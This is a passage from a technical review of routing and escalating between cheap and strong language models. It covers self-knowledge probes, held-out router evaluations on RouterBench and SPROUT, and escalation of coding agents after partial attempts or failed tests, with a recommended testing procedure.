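On balance, the evidence favours trying token probabilities first on short factual questions, provided they come from the finished answer. They can also transfer better to new questions than a trained classifier. Nguyen trained classifiers on embeddings of 1,000 exam questions and tested them on TriviaQA. Averaged over three models, the classifiers' AUROC fell from 0.662 on the exam to 0.546 on TriviaQA, while log-probability's rose from 0.681 to 0.782. For Llama, however, the classifier did slightly better on the exam, at 0.662 against 0.650.

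These AUROCs lead to modest gains in accuracy. On the exam, Nguyen's three small models averaged 35.8% and the large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 78.7%. Escalating the 40% of questions with the lowest log-probability raised accuracy to 55.8%, compared with about 53% for a random 40%. Escalating 80% raised it to 74.1%. Nguyen describes this as preserving 94% of the large model's quality, but escalating a random 80% would have preserved 89%.

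### Before or after the answer

The signal for when to escalate is better after the small model has answered than before. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model so that its hidden states would predict its success. They fitted one probe to the hidden states at the end of the question and another to those at the end of the answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the AUROC was 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, the figures were 0.81 and 0.92.

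A classifier that saw only the question's text scored 0.53 on MedQA and 0.74 on BBH. You can often tell how hard a puzzle is from its wording, while success on a medical question depends more on whether the model knows a particular fact. A high AUROC for predictions made before the model answers can therefore reflect general difficulty as well as self-knowledge. For example, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's code will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the researchers removed its linear effect from the hidden states. Hidden states can also help predict another model's success, as *LLM Router* (2026) proposes for closed models.

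It becomes harder to predict whether a model will answer correctly, before it answers, when the model reasons for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it read mathematics problems. From low to high reasoning effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the signal remained in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

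Even so, probes like these were useful for routing. On the MATH problems, a router that used them to choose among five combinations of model and reasoning effort matched the accuracy of the best combination at about 70% lower cost. It needed a separate probe for each combination.

HARISSA is a cascade that uses both kinds of probe. It tries models from smallest to largest, skips any that its first probe predicts will fail, and accepts the first answer that its second probe rates highly enough. Alkiek and colleagues tested it on Qwen 3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, alongside their own versions of FrugalGPT and Self-REF. The table gives accuracy and average time per question, both rounded. MedMCQA is another set of medical exam questions.

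| Policy | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the 4-billion model | 79% in 10 s | 63% in 8 s | 83% in 6 s |
| FrugalGPT | 69% in 11 s | 60% in 10 s | 71% in 7 s |
| Self-REF | 70% in 11 s | 60% in 9 s | 72% in 7 s |
| HARISSA | 82% in 12 s | 60% in 7 s | 91% in 8 s |
| Always the 27-billion model | 88% in 30 s | 75% in 23 s | 93% in 15 s |

HARISSA beat the other two cascades by 12 points on MedQA and about 20 on BBH, but those cascades were slower and less accurate than always using the 4-billion-parameter model. They ran the smallest model on every question and accepted many of its wrong answers. On MedQA, that model was right 46% of the time, and HARISSA used its answer on 9% of questions. Much of HARISSA's advantage may therefore come from avoiding a weak model, which doesn't require self-knowledge. A cascade that started with the 4-billion-parameter model would be a better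 comparison.

The probes were less useful for choosing among finished answers. When Alkiek and colleagues ran all four models and kept the answer with the highest predicted chance of being right, accuracy on MedQA was 89.7%, only 1.3 points above the largest model alone, and the time per question more than doubled. On MedMCQA, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. At least one of the four models was right on 95.3% of the MedQA questions, but each probe had learned to compare one model's answers, not different models' answers to the same question.

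## Testing routers on kinds of question they were not trained on

In 2024, Ong and colleagues trained their RouteLLM routers on visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The routers had to decide when to call GPT-4 instead of the smaller Mixtral 8x7B, and they did about as well as a random router. Ong and colleagues attributed this to the difference between exam questions and chat. When they added about 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, every router clearly beat random routing. This second test no longer used an unfamiliar kind of question, but it suggests that a small sample of a new kind of question can improve a router more than a lot of other data.

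### Three test designs

The most realistic design is to *hold out a dataset*. Researchers train the router on every dataset but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each dataset. This imitates giving a new kind of question to a router trained on many other kinds. The result depends on what stays in the training data, since leaving out one set of school word problems proves little if another set remains. An average over seven datasets also covers only seven new kinds of question, even if the datasets contain thousands of questions.

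Training a router on one dataset and testing it on another shows which kinds of question are alike for routing. This test is harder than what most routers face in practice, because few engineers would train a router on only one dataset.

Routers can also be tested with models they were not trained on. Ong and colleagues replaced GPT-4 and Mixtral with other pairs of models, without retraining the routers, and the routers still helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat requests. A router can pass this test by recognising questions that most small models find hard, so passing suggests that it has learned about difficulty in general rather than what a particular model knows. The test does not show how a router handles new kinds of question.

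### Training on one dataset

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, trained routers on each of six datasets from RouterBench and tested them on all six. RouterBench records the answers and costs of 11 models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Mixtral. Of the 36 pairs of training and test sets, 30 test transfer to a different dataset.

The scores, which have a maximum of 100, are areas under a curve that plots answer quality against cost. They are not AUROCs. The table shows five of the twelve routers.

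| Router | Same dataset | Other datasets | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nearest neighbours | 76.54 | 73.91 | 2.63 |
| Linear regression | 77.03 | 73.70 | 3.33 |
| Graph neural network | 76.20 | 72.38 | 3.82 |
| Small neural network | 76.45 | 72.23 | 4.22 |
| Linear matrix factorisation | 76.63 | 69.96 | 6.67 |

Routers trained on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, did well on MMLU but poorly on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Routers trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did well on MBPP but poorly on MMLU. Li attributes this to differing degrees of shift between the datasets, but answer format might explain it more precisely. HellaSwag and MMLU are both multiple-choice. GSM8K and MBPP have little subject matter in common, but both require a written solution.

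Li concludes that nearest neighbours may be more robust because it can adapt to new questions by using the most relevant training examples. But in this test, none of the 100 neighbours came from the same dataset as the question. Averaging over that many examples probably gives roughly each model's overall record, which is a sensible default for an unfamiliar question but doesn't adapt to it. Linear regression also scored almost the same as nearest neighbours on other datasets, and its drop was larger mainly because it started higher. The test had no best-single-model baseline, so it can't show whether any of these routers was worth using on a new dataset.

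### Where the neighbours come from

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, included that baseline and examined which training questions a router relies on. They used 34,771 RouterBench questions from seven datasets, and 43,887 questions from six datasets in SPROUT, a similar benchmark with 13 models. A router's score on a question is

utility = r − λc

where r is the mark for the chosen model's answer, from 0 to 1, and c is the cost in dollars. At λ = 100, a correct answer is worth one cent, and at λ = 10 it is worth ten cents. The researchers averaged the results over 13 values of λ from 0 to 500. Six of these make a correct answer worth two cents or less, so the averages give considerable weight to saving money.

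They began with an in-distribution test, using ordinary text embeddings to find each question's 100 nearest training questions. On RouterBench, an average of 95.5% of these came from the question's own dataset, compared with about 30% of randomly selected training questions. On SPROUT, the share was 97.3%. A simple classifier could identify a RouterBench question's dataset from its embedding 99.97% of the time.

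This helps explain why so many router designs level off at about the same score on the kinds of question they were trained on. On RouterBench, a nearest-neighbour router averaged 0.7282, while a table that assigned one model to each dataset, or to each subject within a dataset, averaged 0.7229. The router chose a different model from the table for 29% of questions, but its net gain was only 0.0054. The best single model averaged 0.6994, so most of the benefit of routing came from recognising the dataset or subject.

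A router can't recognise a dataset that is missing from its training data. When the researchers held out each dataset in turn, a single other dataset supplied on average 78.4% of a RouterBench question's neighbours and 84.1% of a SPROUT question's.

To see whether the dataset that supplied the most neighbours was the right one to rely on, the researchers predicted the models' relative utilities from each remaining dataset separately. On RouterBench, it gave the most accurate predictions in only 7 of 91 comparisons (seven held-out datasets at 13 values of λ). Picking one of the six remaining datasets at random would succeed about 15 times on average. On SPROUT, it gave the most accurate predictions in 21 of 78 comparisons, against about 16 by chance. Results at similar values of λ tend to agree, so these comparisons amount to far fewer than 91 and 78 independent tests. Still, there is little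 sign that similar text leads a router to the most useful dataset.

The advantage of nearest neighbours disappeared. They averaged 0.6615 on RouterBench, against 0.6618 for the best single model, which the researchers chose separately for each λ using only the training datasets. On SPROUT they averaged 0.7529 against 0.7575. Although the RouterBench averages were nearly equal, the scores differed widely at some values of λ. Nearest neighbours scored 0.6225 against the single model's 0.5445 at λ = 50, but 0.5057 against 0.5983 at λ = 100.

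### A misleading neighbour

Retrieving similar questions with text embeddings can go wrong. For GSM8K's word problems, this method retrieved mainly MMLU questions, although MT-Bench's open-ended requests were the best guide to how the models' scores compared on GSM8K.

Suppose a GSM8K problem asks how many rolls a baker sold in a day, and its nearest neighbour is an MMLU arithmetic question about a shop. The two look alike, but a model can answer the MMLU question with one letter, while it writes out its working for the GSM8K problem. The table assumes a 100-token question, one token for the letter and 200 tokens for the working. It uses the prices Li lists for RouterBench: $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-4, and $0.60 per million tokens of either kind for Mixtral. The chances of success are invented, and λ is 100.

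| Model | Chance of being right | Cost according to the neighbour | Estimated utility | Real cost | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.10 cents | **0.80** | 0.70 cents | 0.20 |
| Mixtral | 0.65 | 0.01 cents | 0.64 | 0.02 cents | **0.63** |

The router would choose GPT-4, which costs seven times as much as the router estimated from the neighbour, and lose 0.43 of utility. Its estimates of the models' chances of success are exactly right in this example, so a better self-knowledge predictor wouldn't help.

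### Reading the question with a language model

Torti and colleagues replaced the text embedding with hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model processes the question without generating any text, and the router uses the last token's activations at layer 21 of 28. Qwen isn't one of the models the router can choose, so these states don't measure any candidate's self-knowledge, unlike those in ProbeDirichlet, which come from the small model itself.

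Text embedding models learn to place passages with similar meanings close together. Qwen was trained to respond to instructions, so its hidden state at the end of a question plausibly reflects the kind of answer that should follow. On RouterBench, 76.4% of the neighbours found with text embeddings had the same answer format as the held-out question (multiple-choice or free-form), compared with 99.9% of those found with hidden states. On SPROUT, the shares were 58.9% and 90.2%. The neighbours of GSM8K problems were now mainly MBPP and MT-Bench questions.

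Nearest neighbours improved from 0.6615 to 0.7007 on RouterBench and from 0.7529 to 0.7731 on SPROUT. To find out why, the researchers separately replaced the router's estimates of cost and answer quality.

| Source of the estimates | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Both from text embeddings | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Only cost from hidden states | 0.6965 | 0.7560 |
| Only answer quality from hidden states | 0.6754 | 0.7709 |
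| Both from hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

On RouterBench, better cost estimates alone gave about 90% of the gain. The researchers also tried a much simpler fix, which kept the text embeddings but allowed only neighbours with the same answer format, and this raised the score to 0.6974. On SPROUT, most of the gain came from better estimates of which model would answer well, and the format filter reached only 0.7584.

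Most of the average improvement on each benchmark came from one dataset. GSM8K makes up 21% of the RouterBench questions but produced about 88% of the improvement on that benchmark. OpenHermes, a collection of general instructions, produced about 90% of the improvement on SPROUT. The gains on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU were all below 0.005, and using hidden states lowered the score by 0.035 on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on long stories.

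The researchers had picked layer 21 using earlier results from RouterBench, so the choice wasn't independent of the test. They repeated the comparison with every layer from 15 to 28, and nearest neighbours using hidden states beat the text version on both benchmarks at every layer. But they compared only one text encoder with one source of hidden states, and other pairs might give different results.

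### Combining several datasets

Even with better neighbours, a router may draw nearly all its evidence from one dataset. Torti and colleagues also tried a rule called Family Adaptation, which spreads the weight. It trains a linear classifier to recognise the training datasets. For a new question x, the classifier gives a probability p(f | x) for each dataset f, and the router estimates each model's utility as

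û(x, m) = Σ p(f | x) (r̄ − λc̄)

where r̄ and c̄ are model m's average mark and cost on dataset f. The probabilities can't identify the question's true source, since it is not among the options, but they can indicate which known datasets it resembles.

Suppose the classifier assigns a word problem to MT-Bench with probability 0.5, to MBPP with probability 0.3 and to MMLU with probability 0.2. Model A's average utilities on these datasets are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80, and model B's are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.70. The weighted averages are 0.610 for A and 0.625 for B, so the router chooses B. If it used only the MMLU averages, it would choose A.

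With text embeddings, this rule averaged 0.7006 on held-out RouterBench datasets, almost the same as nearest neighbours with hidden states. Using hidden states as well raised it to 0.7157. On familiar datasets, however, it scored 0.7217 with hidden states, compared with 0.7352 for nearest neighbours. The rule stores only one average mark and one average cost per model for each dataset, which makes it less precise on familiar questions but apparently less prone to error on unfamiliar ones.

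### Giving nearer examples more weight

Ordinary nearest-neighbour routing gives the hundredth neighbour as much influence as the first. Patel, Jali and colleagues (2025), in *ProxRouter*, reduce the influence of distant examples by giving each neighbour a weight proportional to

exp(−d / τ)

where d is its distance from the new question and τ controls how quickly the weight falls. They set 1/τ to 20. Suppose 25 of the 100 neighbours are relevant and lie at a distance of 0.2, while the other 75 lie at 0.3. With equal weights, the relevant examples supply 25% of the estimate. With proximity weighting, they supply 71%.

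A version for clusters multiplies this weight by the number of questions in the cluster divided by their average distance from its centre, so large, compact clusters count for more. It also combines all clusters instead of using only the nearest.

Patel and colleagues tested 14 models on ten datasets. They removed some datasets entirely from the clustering router's training data, but kept about 25 mathematics questions in the nearest-neighbour router's. The scores are again areas under an accuracy-cost curve, calculated only on the unfamiliar questions.

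| Unfamiliar questions | Router | Without weighting | With weighting | Trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag and MedQA | Clusters | 70.68 | 74.88 | 78.36 |
| LogiQA, CommonsenseQA and BBH | Clusters | 63.39 | 66.18 | 67.25 |
| GSM8K and SVAMP | Neighbours | 38.55 | 46.64 | 60.77 |

Weighting closed 55% and 72% of the gap for the clustering router and 36% for the nearest-neighbour router. Scores on familiar questions changed by less than a point. The method can't help much if none of the training examples is relevant, because even the nearest ones will be misleading.

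The large gap on mathematics partly reflects a reversal in the models' ranking. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 77% on GSM8K, while Llama 3.3 70B, the largest in the pool, scored 41%. But Llama scored 86% on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, so its low GSM8K score may be due to the prompt or the marking. If the marking was the problem, routers partly had to learn which models' answers the marking program could parse.

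To measure such reversals, the researchers list the five best models for the new questions and the five best for a familiar dataset, then divide the number of models on both lists by the number on at least one. If three models appear on both lists, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Overlap with the familiar datasets was lower for the mathematics sets than for the other unfamiliar sets. The researchers suggest retraining the router when the overlap falls below a chosen threshold, but measuring it requires running every model on some of the new questions and marking the answers.

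Torti and colleagues later tested the clustering version of ProxRouter against the best single model. With text embeddings, its average score was higher than the single model's on RouterBench (0.6764 vs. 0.6618) but lower on SPROUT (0.7483 vs. 0.7575).

DecoR, another router, matches questions by the skills they require, so it would match the problem about the baker with other multi-step calculations, whatever their subject. This could improve the estimates of which model will succeed, but it would correct the cost estimates only if questions that require the same skill also get answers of similar length.

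The table compares the repairs on held-out datasets, using averages over all 13 values of λ from Torti and colleagues. SharedTrunkNet is adapted from the neural network in *LLM Router*.

| Router | RouterBench: text / hidden states | SPROUT: text / hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.6615 / 0.7007 | 0.7529 / 0.7731 |
| Avengers-Pro (clusters) | 0.6662 / 0.6581 | 0.7439 / 0.7714 |
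| ProxRouter (clusters) | 0.6764 / 0.6984 | 0.7483 / 0.7764 |
| Linear regression | 0.6796 / 0.6902 | 0.7674 / 0.7712 |
| Family Adaptation | 0.7006 / 0.7157 | 0.7603 / 0.7767 |
| SharedTrunkNet | – / 0.6949 | – / 0.7829 |

Hidden states helped in all but one case, Avengers-Pro on RouterBench. No router was best on both benchmarks.

### No gain in accuracy

These improvements appear only when the score includes cost. At λ = 0, where only answer quality matters, none of the routers beat the best single model on held-out datasets. The table gives some of the average scores.

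| Policy at λ = 0 | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.21% | 84.45% |
| Nearest neighbours, text | 79.00% | 80.35% |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden states | 78.54% | 82.43% |
| Linear regression, text | 79.21% | 83.28% |
| Family Adaptation, hidden states | 79.21% | 81.63% |
| Oracle | 91.89% | 97.66% |

The routers that scored exactly 79.21% on RouterBench had almost certainly learned to send every question to the best single model. On SPROUT, routing lowered the average score by one to four points. The oracle scored far higher on both benchmarks, but part of its lead is luck because each model answered each question only once.

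The best single model was a weaker baseline when cost counted, as it does in most real systems. The researchers chose it using the training datasets, where answers could be much shorter or longer than on the held-out one. On RouterBench its score rose from 0.4959 at λ = 75 to 0.5983 at λ = 100. A fixed choice of models can't score higher when cost counts for more, so the models chosen at λ = 100 would have scored at least 0.5983 at λ = 75. The models chosen at λ = 75 were too expensive for the new questions.

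The opposite error probably occurred on SPROUT. At λ = 5, where a correct answer is worth 20 cents, the baseline scored 0.7669 and the best router 0.8118. Extrapolating from the baseline's scores at λ = 0 and 0.5 suggests that the most accurate model would have scored about 0.82, so continuing to use that model would have worked slightly better than any of the routers. On RouterBench, the first clear gain over the most accurate model came at λ = 10, where Family Adaptation with hidden states scored 0.7661 and the most accurate model 0.7596. These crossover points reflect the prices of old models and would be different today.

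Knowing something about the new questions can matter as much as having a better router. When every dataset was represented in the training data, the best single model averaged 0.6994 on RouterBench and 0.7868 on SPROUT. On held-out datasets, a nearest-neighbour router using hidden states matched the RouterBench figure, but no router reached the SPROUT figure.

### A held-out test to copy

An engineer who already has a record of every model's marks and costs can run this test without calling the models again.

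1. **Group the questions by kind.** Use the source, subject and answer format. Put near-duplicates in the same group, as Patel and colleagues did with GSM8K and SVAMP. Otherwise, a close relative of the held-out questions will remain in the training data.

2. **Hold out one group at a time.** Choose every setting, such as the number of neighbours, the layer or τ, using only the other groups. The best way is to hold out each of those in turn as well, so that the settings suit unfamiliar questions.

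3. **Compare the router with simple policies.** Include the best single model for each value of λ, chosen from the training groups, and the most accurate model regardless of cost. Add a random router that calls each model as often as the real one does. Also train the router with the held-out group included, and test it on questions from that group that it hasn't seen. This shows how much the lack of familiar examples costs.

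4. **Use realistic values of λ.** If a correct answer is worth between five and twenty cents, test λ from 5 to 20. An average over a much wider range can hide a loss at the prices that matter.

5. **Report each group separately.** Then give an average that counts every group equally, beside one that counts every question equally. For the switch to hidden states on RouterBench, Torti and colleagues found a gain of 0.0625 by the first method and 0.0391 by the second.

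6. **Find the cause of any failure.** Check which groups supply the neighbours and whether their answer formats match. Measure errors in predicted cost and predicted success separately, then replace each estimate with the recorded value to see which error does more harm. If cost is the problem, a filter on answer format may be enough.

7. **Return a few marked questions to the training data.** Add 25, then 100, then 400 from the held-out group, and test on the rest each time. This shows roughly how many new questions someone will have to mark when an unfamiliar kind starts to arrive.

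8. **Choose a fallback.** If the router doesn't beat a fixed model on most of the held-out groups, send unfamiliar questions to that model. Li suggests treating a question as unfamiliar if its k-th nearest neighbour is unusually far away. The held-out groups can test this alarm as well, by showing how many of their questions it catches and how many familiar ones it flags by mistake.

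## Escalating after a partial attempt

Two users report that a program's export button produces an empty file. One bug is a typo in a file name. The other occurs because the program never stores the data it should export, and fixing it means redesigning several modules. A cheap model could fix the typo, but the redesign probably needs a stronger one. A query-only router receives the same words in both reports. A *coding agent*, a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands over a series of turns, could find the difference after opening a few files.

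### What the description leaves out

*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) argues that cases like this set a minimum error for any router that reads only the description. The table gives invented figures for the two bugs. Each entry is a model's chance of success minus its price, with the price measured in correct answers as in the gain rule.

| | Typo | Redesign | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
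| Cheap model | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.450 |
| Strong model | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.525 |

If the two kinds of bug are equally common, a router that can't tell them apart should always call the strong model, for an average of 0.525. A router that can averages (0.85 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.625. More training data can't close this gap, because the description doesn't include which kind of bug it is.

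The general argument uses the identity max(a, b) = ½(a + b + |a − b|). Let U₁ and U₂ be the two models' utilities on a task, and let Z be whatever the router knows about it. The best average utility it can reach is

V(Z) = ½ E[U₁ + U₂] + ½ E|E[U₁ − U₂ | Z]|

The first term is the same for every router. The second is half the average absolute lead that the router can see. In the example, the cheap model leads by 0.20 on typos and trails by 0.35 on redesigns, so the average absolute lead is 0.275. From the description, the router can see only the average lead, −0.075, because leads in opposite directions partly cancel. Half the difference between 0.275 and 0.075 is the missing 0.10. The absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values, so extra information can't lower V.

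Son and colleagues add that V rises whenever the extra turns reveal anything about the strong model's lead, but the information raises V only if it can change the router's choice. If the strong model leads by 0.1 on one bug and 0.3 on the other, the router should choose it both times, so telling the bugs apart gains nothing. V also leaves out the cost of the extra turns, and it describes the best possible router, which a trained one may not match.

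Real bug reports usually contain more clues to their difficulty than the two in the example. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a predictor that uses only the problem statement and reaches an AUROC of 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects.

### Reading the first few turns

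SWE-Router lets a cheap model work on the task for a fixed number of turns, from one to four in the experiments. In each turn the model writes out its reasoning, issues a command and reads the output. A *value model*, here a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then estimates from this partial record the chance that the cheap model will solve the task. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the cheap model continues. Otherwise a strong model starts again from the original task description, because a model that reads another's reasoning can adopt its mistakes.

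Son and colleagues trained the value model on runs from 400 of the 500 SWE-bench issues and tested it on the other 100. The training data also included about 1,700 runs per cheap model from SWE-smith, a collection of artificial bugs. The strong model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 70.4% of all 500 issues at 78 cents per issue. Of the cheap models, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 62.4% at 4.5 cents and GPT-5 mini solved 55.6% at 3.3 cents.

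The routing score in the table is the area under a curve of issues solved against cost. Always using the cheap model gives the point (0, 0) and always using the strong one gives (1, 1), so random escalation should score about 0.5. The last column covers SWE-smith bugs from software projects not included in the SWE-smith training runs.

| Cheap model | Turns read | AUROC, SWE-bench | Routing score, SWE-bench | Routing score, SWE-smith |
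|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 0.613 | 0.549 | 0.626 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.594 | 0.703 | 0.482 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 0.617 | 0.709 | 0.546 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0.620 | 0.627 | 0.555 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2 | 0.605 | 0.780 | 0.567 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 0.596 | 0.718 | 0.569 |

On SWE-bench, reading two turns raised the routing score by 0.15 with either cheap model, but the AUROC fell slightly. If the turns had helped predict whether the cheap model would succeed, the AUROC should have risen too. The value model may have become better at identifying issues that only Gemini could solve, although its training labels contained no information about Gemini. Chance could also explain much of the gain. Gemini solves about eight more issues per hundred than DeepSeek, so solving one more issue at every threshold would raise the routing score by about 0.125. On SWE-smith, the extra turns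 made almost no difference with DeepSeek and lowered the score with GPT-5 mini.

The exploratory turns cost little at these prices. Even a complete DeepSeek run would add only about 6% to the cost of calling Gemini, and the router abandons the run after at most four turns. The discarded turns would add a larger percentage if the two models were closer in price.

### A hard task or a bad run

A partial record can show that the task is hard or that this attempt is going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues separated the two by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task. A predictor that only detects hard tasks can have a high AUROC over all runs but only 0.5, or chance, within each task, like a probe that only identifies the question set.

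In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data, tools that monitor a run from its early turns had within-task AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping unpromising runs early became worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes on an agent's hidden states can predict failure from the first round. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early probes also did poorly within a task, so the probes in *Doomed from the Start* may mostly have detected hard tasks.

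This is less of a problem for escalation than for deciding whether to restart the same model. A task that needs a redesign will still need one on the next attempt, so recognising such a task is enough to justify a stronger model. The problem does suggest that a router should use the early turns to learn about the code, and give little weight to signs that the agent is struggling. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's early uncertainty predicted failure poorly on long research tasks, where agents often abandon one line of search for another. Retrying after the agent had finished worked better than intervening midway.

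Waiting for an attempt to finish before escalating wastes compute, though. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), only 18% of failed coding runs stopped soon after the agent made an error it could not recover from.

### Passing on what the cheap model found

*Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cheap model's work, whereas SWE-Router discards it when escalating. A 7-billion-parameter searcher explores the code and writes roughly a page of notes, including the files involved, the dead ends and a test that should reproduce the bug. The system runs that test and deletes it from the notes if it doesn't fail on the unrepaired code. A router then chooses one of four stronger models, which receives the issue and the notes.

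On 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the system solved 159 at a total cost of $0.23 per solved task. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 158 at $1.27. But a version without a router, which always gave the notes to the cheapest of the four models, did equally well. The saving therefore came from using a cheaper model with notes, and routing added nothing measurable.

Routing also had little room to improve accuracy. NS and colleagues examined published results on three benchmarks and found that the strongest model had solved 77% to 94% of the tasks that weaker models solved.

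### Learning from finished tasks

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, use the results of attempts to improve later choices of model. Their router, ACRouter, has three parts. The *orchestrator* picks a model by combining votes from a small fine-tuned language model and a set of rules, using a table of the best model for each kind of task and the ten most similar past tasks. After the chosen model attempts the task, the *verifier* checks the result, for example by running the code in an isolated environment, and scores it from 0 to 1. The *memory* stores the task's embedding with the model, score and cost.

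If a cheap model fails on several repair jobs, ACRouter retrieves those failures when a similar job arrives, and its orchestrator can choose another model. Unlike SWE-Router, ACRouter doesn't help with the tasks that already failed.

The researchers tested it on CodeRouterBench, a set of about 10,000 coding tasks with recorded results from eight models. Nine kinds of task need only a single reply, such as completing a function. The researchers trained routers on 7,080 of these tasks and tested them on 2,919 others, then on 176 *agentic* tasks, which require many turns of work on a whole code base.

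| Policy | Familiar kinds | Agentic tasks | Cost of agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained classifiers | 46.2–47.3% | 8.9–21.4% | $9.50–$16.79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.2% | 14.3% | $9.86 |
| Random choice | 38.8% | 31.3% | $36.76 |
| Fine-tuned 0.8-billion Qwen3.5 | 46.4% | 55.4% | $74.81 |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.8% | 57.1% | $89.28 |
| ACRouter | 50.0% | 62.5% | $52.97 |
| Always GPT-5.4 | 42.2% | 75.0% | $41.04 |

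The classifiers performed about as well as one another on familiar tasks but worse than random choice on agentic ones. Their low costs suggest that they had learned which cheap models do well on short tasks. Several of those models are poor agents. One classifier solved 8.93% of tasks for $9.50, and Qwen3-Max alone solved the same share for $9.58, so the classifier probably sent nearly every task to Qwen3-Max. This failure is more severe than in the held-out tests of query-only routers, where the new questions still needed only one reply.

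ACRouter solved slightly more tasks than always using Opus and cost about 40% less. The published percentages and error totals fit 112 agentic tasks better than 176. With 112 tasks, ACRouter would have solved 70 and Opus 64. ACRouter would also have solved eight more than the fine-tuned Qwen router, which gets no feedback. Two simpler routers that also learned from feedback solved fewer than half the tasks, so feedback alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

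GPT-5.4 did better than any router and cost less than ACRouter. Its result, 132 of 176 tasks solved, comes from a later run, so the comparison isn't exact. An engineer who had only the familiar tasks would have chosen Opus as the best single model, because it scored slightly higher on them. Testing the models on a few dozen agentic tasks would probably have revealed GPT-5.4's lead and made the router unnecessary.

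### Running the tests first

When a task comes with tests, the system can check an attempt before accepting it. Berlanga's *A Contextual Bandit for Cheap-vs-Expensive Code Generation*, a student project at Stanford, compared learned routers with a simple rule that calls a large model if a small model's code fails any visible test. The project then scored the final code on hidden tests. The small model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder. The large one was Qwen 3.7 Max on MBPP's Python tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the other two benchmarks.

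| Test set | Small model | Large model | Test, then escalate | Call rate | Cost relative to large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 78.5% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 16.9% | 26% |
| HumanEval+ | 79.3% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 14.6% | 19% |
| MBPP+ | 72.5% | 82.3% | 82.5% | 17.7% | 23% |

The rule matched the large model while calling it on about one task in six. The cost figures treat the small model as free. If running the small model cost a fifth as much as running the large one, the MBPP figure would rise from 26% to 46%.

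A learned router that was given the small model's code and test results did about as well as the simple rule on MBPP. Unlike the simple rule, though, it needs a threshold, and the one set on MBPP didn't transfer to the other two datasets. Berlanga trained the router five times with different random seeds, and one version escalated only 2.6% of tasks on those datasets. Resetting the thresholds with labeled tasks from them raised the average score from 83.3% to 88.9%.

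These conditions are favourable because the tasks are short and all come with tests, whereas someone who asks for a quick script may supply none. On MBPP+, an oracle reached 86.2%, partly because some of the small model's programs passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

A failed test also doesn't show that the task needs a larger model. In *CodeRescue*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a router to decide, after a failure, whether the small model should repair its code using the error message, the small model should start again with a new plan, or a large model should take over. With GPT-5.4 nano as the small model and GPT-5.4 as the large one, one setting of the router solved more of the failed tasks than always escalating did, at 35% of the recovery cost.

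### Recorded and live runs

Researchers can test a router by looking up recorded answers, without rerunning the models, as long as it chooses one model for the whole task. This method is less reliable when a router switches models partway, because the new model's actions may lead to files and error messages that aren't in the record.

In *TwinRouterBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested routers that choose a model for every turn, both on recorded runs and live. For the recorded test, they took successful runs by strong models, replaced one turn at a time with a cheaper model's, and continued each run to the end. If the run still succeeded without extra turns, they labelled the cheaper class of model as sufficient for that turn. This produced 970 labelled turns from five kinds of work. The live test used 100 SWE-bench issues.

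| Router | Saving on recorded turns | Live issues solved | Live model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 74 | $54.73 |
| SR-KNN (nearest neighbours) | 56% | 75 | $55.61 |
| UncommonRoute, fixed rules | 16% | 73 | $172.56 |
| UncommonRoute, trained on the recorded turns | – | 75 | $25.66 |

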